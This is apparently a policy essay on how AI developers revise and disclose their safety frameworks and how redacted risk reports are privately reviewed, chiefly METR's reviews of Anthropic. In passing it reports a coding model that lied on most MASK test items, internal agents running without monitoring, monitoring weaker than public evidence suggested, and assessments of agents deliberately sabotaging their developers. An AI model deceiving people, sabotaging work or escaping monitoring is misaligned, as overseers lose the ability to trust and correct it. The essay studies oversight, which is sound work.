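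In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI advertised "stronger requirements" for what it means to minimize risk sufficiently, but Zhu classed 30 of the revision's 32 material changes to existing commitments as weakenings. Both descriptions could be fair, since a company can tighten one important rule while loosening many smaller ones, and Zhu's study doesn't weight changes by importance.

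A longer explanation doesn't seem to help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, at about 14,000 words, explains at length why the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it omits other changes, such as the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Explanations with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

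A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, shows changes more completely than a written summary. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five revisions but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced one of those revisions in full and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Anthropic fully announced only three of them in its written summaries. Even the redline didn't show whether the other two made the policy stricter or looser.

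Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but two that Meta made in March 2025 were material. In one, Meta deleted "match or" from the framework's statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only equal the most capable ones.

The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the first three were no longer on the company's portal when Zhu looked. According to the March 2026 entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories. Readers can't compare the old tiers with the new ones, even though the framework is the document regulators can enforce.

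### How far to trust the numbers

No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Other Claude models repeated the coding to test its reliability, and Zhu re-examined every row where a repeat run disagreed. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies under study, so a check by other people or by another company's model would be useful, and Zhu has released the materials for doing one.

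The models agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed less on whether the company had announced it, and on a sample of fifty rows, two of the models fell below the usual minimum agreement for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Zhu's own review lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent. The strict rate is therefore more robust, although it depends on treating a vague mention as no announcement.

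Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write a changelog may simply describe the changes they care about. Nobody has applied the measure to comparable documents in other industries, so it isn't clear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

### A duty to list every change

California requires companies to justify a material revision, and under the EU's Code they are expected to tell the AI Office how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can meet both duties with a general statement that leaves readers to find the individual changes themselves. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions that companies finished before California's law took effect and 67 percent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but they show no sign of improvement.

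Zhu proposes that companies list each material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. A redline would meet this requirement, although Zhu warns that a company could hide important edits among trivial ones. Companies would probably also dispute which changes are material. They would have little basis for objecting that the list reveals confidential information, since both versions of the framework are already public.

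### What the broader scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-.

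These grades are weak evidence of whether a company publishes its safety framework in full. The ten indicators behind them include publishing system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), reporting serious incidents and signing voluntary codes. Another is whether the company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which has more to do with its opinions than its openness. The index grades frameworks separately, and Anthropic received the highest of those grades, a B-. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. That agrees with SaferAI's findings, but the two assessments aren't fully independent, since the index's four framework indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four groups of criteria.

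The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures which categories of information developers disclose about their models. According to Zhu, its 2025 edition shows that transparency declined after an earlier improvement. The index doesn't measure whether companies disclose later changes to a document.

AI Lab Watch scored companies' wider safety practices until its author stopped maintaining it in September 2025. It gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI gave Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues explain that they credited Meta for more explicit written commitments, while other assessments also count work such as safety research and model cards.

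### Whether scorecards reward paperwork

The reversal between Meta and Google DeepMind suggests the objection that a study of documents rewards good writing, which Stelling and colleagues largely accept. Such a study would score a company too low if it had strong internal practices but a sparse framework, and too high if it made fine promises but followed through poorly. Their criteria also don't measure whether a company has set a clear threshold at the wrong level.

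Companies appear to do more than their frameworks commit them to. OpenAI scored only 25 percent for its commitment to let third parties replicate its evaluations, because the wording leaves the decision to the company. Yet the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because of the range of outside testers it works with. Google publishes model cards, although SaferAI found no commitment to do so in Google's framework. These unwritten practices have some value, but a company can end them without breaking a promise.

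The Midas Project has documented the opposite problem. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could catch the discrepancy only because xAI had published a number. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general test of whether a risk is acceptable, and Zhu found no explanation from the company for the change.

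The same kind of dispute is harder to settle when a framework's wording is looser. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but no independent body was responsible for deciding what it required before the release.

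Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a company ran new safety tests. Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think reasoning mode the same month, and its framework calls for new evaluations when performance rises materially. A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the evaluations of an earlier model applied, then added that Google had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. Google may have done more than it showed the public, but someone would have to see the results to know whether the tests were thorough.

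## Whether private review can replace publication

In a private review, a company writes a full document and a public version with parts removed, then gives the full one to a reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential. The reviewer compares the two and tells the public whether the missing parts support the company's conclusion. Google could have settled the dispute over Deep Think this way, by showing its test results to a trusted outsider and letting that person report on them.

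A company might set an alarm to sound when an account sends out more than 50 gigabytes in a day, and keep that limit confidential. A reviewer who knew the limit could report that it was too high to stop a thief who took data slowly. Readers would learn that the safeguard was weak without learning the number, although the report would also encourage a thief.

Private review gives the public the reviewer's conclusion without the evidence behind it. How far people can trust that conclusion depends on what the reviewer saw and whether the company could have suppressed unfavorable findings.

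### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, turns this idea into a procedure for risk reports, which the company promises to publish every three to six months. The policy lists four grounds for redaction: legal and contractual duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Candour isn't among them, but the list is explicitly open-ended, so Anthropic could still cite candour as a reason. The company must disclose that each redaction exists, but it only aims to justify each one and warns that the justification will often be "very high-level".

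In a full external review, the reviewer receives Anthropic's report within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and how the company could reduce the risk.

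Without revealing the redacted content, the reviewer must also describe the general scope of the redactions, say whether the stated reasons are convincing, and judge whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests against society's interest in transparency. The reviewer must also say whether any redaction is material to a disagreement with the report. This disclosure is probably the most useful to an outsider, because it separates the trivial redactions from the important ones.

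Anthropic promises not to restrict what reviewers publish, including complaints about its conduct, as long as they protect confidential information. This is an improvement on the version of its policy that SaferAI scored. SaferAI had given all twelve companies zero for letting evaluators report without interference.

However, the policy requires a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

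A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models cross that threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress has doubled, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether to agree with the report.

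Anthropic alone decides whether a model is highly capable. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with a role in the company's governance) decides that it is. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version hides too much, but their objections can't make a review compulsory if the company has concluded that its models are below the capability threshold. Under these rules, Anthropic could redact most of a report on a less capable model without having to bring in a reviewer.

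The Trust can close that gap, because it can request a review of any risk report or section. It had not requested one when Anthropic published its August 2026 report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of work.

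### METR's reviews up to May 2026

METR began reading Anthropic's unredacted reports before the company wrote these rules. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews. METR could therefore compare the version the public would see with the full one. It cautioned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to manipulate the review.

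In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, and it answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR assessed both the text of 11 February and a revised text received on 3 March, before Anthropic had updated the public version. METR promised to publish an updated review if changes in the final version materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could publish a different text from the one that was reviewed.

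METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

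Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report. Yet the report's argument depended heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey, which the report only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. As with vague frameworks, a reviewer who checks only the redactions will miss anything the company never put in the document.

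METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), also from May, assessed the danger that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could deliberately cause harm there. The four companies gave METR access to internal models, including their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

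METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, but it is still valuable because METR had seen the redacted material.

### The October and November reviews

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August 2026 report for METR, using only its internal version. They called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

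After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could correct that impression without disclosing the examples, which is the purpose of private review. But readers still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the company's prepublication check. Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because the company can allow favourable ones and block the rest. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun work before Anthropic announced closer access for METR, and they expected different terms in future. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that under the new arrangement six METR staff have nearly the same access as Anthropic's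 risk team, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

On 5 November, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

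Readers can examine some of the support for this. Using Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities, METR estimated that the recent rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions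 were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

| Assessment | What METR saw | The company's control over publication | Effect of the withheld material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Approval of non-public evidence, but no editorial control | Little that mattered to the conclusions, apart from noted exceptions |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction rights, both unused | Monitoring looked weaker than in the public evidence |
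| Research speed at Anthropic, 5 November | Eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data | Right to redact any non-public information | The public can't see most of the best evidence |

The difference between May and November is probably due largely to the subject. A company can describe how an AI agent misbehaved without telling its rivals how to build a better model, but evidence about why its research has sped up would be useful to them. If so, private review leaves the public with the least evidence on the questions where commercial secrets and safety overlap most. The speed of research is one of these questions because faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner.

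METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. That uncertainty makes the redactions more of a problem. One honest reviewer could confirm a simple fact for everybody, such as whether an alarm works. But when experts who have seen the evidence are unsure how to interpret it, more experts would help, and they can't do that without seeing it.

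### A close call on research speed

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said about research speed in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

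The public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it concealed that the judgment was a close one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This also matters for the review rules, because a doubling of progress is one of the tests for a "highly capable" model. Anthropic decides whether its models have met that test, partly on evidence that it has redacted. It can also revise the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the recent policy changes on its contents page. The public learned about the close call because Anthropic let METR carry out a review that the rules didn't require. That counts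 in the company's favour, but it doesn't show that the compulsory rule would have produced the same result.

### What a redacted report can still reveal

The public version of the August report contains substantive disclosures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its headline from one of them. Anthropic could report this large and embarrassing failure of a safeguard without explaining how to build a weapon or get past a working filter. Mowshowitz discusses other unflattering disclosures, including agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring or restrictions, and a production training run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. The report also has an appendix on how Anthropic monitors the internal use of its models, with a section on the important limitations.

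A company that can publish all this will struggle to argue that security requires it to hide failures in general, though security may justify withholding the details of how to exploit them. But readers still depend on the company to choose which failures to include, and so, to a lesser degree, does a reviewer who receives only the internal report.

Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether a draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model's review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment. A model can search far more material than a few visiting researchers can read, so this kind of review might catch unintentional omissions. It can't replace an outside reviewer, because Anthropic trained the model and the report is about whether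 such models are trustworthy.

### Whether the public can trust the reviewer

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the company's case for private review. Anthropic won't publish everything relevant, such as details of computing power and training, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

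Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to "verify", and researchers haven't settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Other scientists therefore need to see the evidence and form their own views. Rival companies need it too, because they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, and private sharing between competitors has proved difficult.

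Cotra also points out that published evidence lets outsiders judge the reviewers' work. If a reviewer reports only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that secrets and limited staff time rule out complete transparency. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for example, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as its authors can, which no reader of the November assessment could do.

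METR has some protection against pressure from the companies it reviews. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It still needs companies to give it access, which could tempt it to soften its findings. The record so far is mildly reassuring, since METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and Anthropic had given it more access by October.

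Every reviewer is another place from which secrets can leak. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. METR had said in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. These risks justify choosing reviewers carefully and limiting their number, but they are a poor reason to prevent a reviewer from publishing a conclusion.

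### Confidential disclosure to governments

A company could instead show the full text to public officials, as the EU's Code already requires and California's law requires for some summaries. The British Parliament is now testing whether Anthropic will share confidential material voluntarily. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to the company on 27 November 2026 to ask about the redactions in METR's assessment and request the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

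Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. Byrne has a point, because White's reason applies to rivals, and the committee isn't one. Anthropic could answer that politicians and their staff might leak the information, which it couldn't then take back. It would have to explain why a parliamentary committee can't protect the material if a small nonprofit can.

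The case for telling governments is stronger than this one exchange suggests. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order a company to fix a safeguard. A government with the right laws can, and it can also punish a company for lying to it. Officials can compare a company's claims with classified intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers, which private reviewers normally can't see. Voters can also remove a government, but have no say over who runs METR.

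Under private review, the public still has to trust the reviewer. A government reviewer may want its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or may be one of their customers, and either interest could make it reluctant to announce bad news. It may also lack expertise of its own. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, so public and private review may rely partly on the same people.

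This problem is more serious with the White House's September 2026 framework for reviewing models, because the framework itself is unpublished. Secrecy stops developers from tailoring their models to the tests and stops attackers from searching the framework for dangers the government has neglected. But citizens who can't read the framework don't know what officials look for or what result would lead them to object, so they would learn very little from an announcement that a model had passed. The reasons for hiding test questions don't obviously apply to the standard for passing. The government could publish that standard, who applies it and what happens when a model fails, while keeping the questions and the companies' technical details secret.
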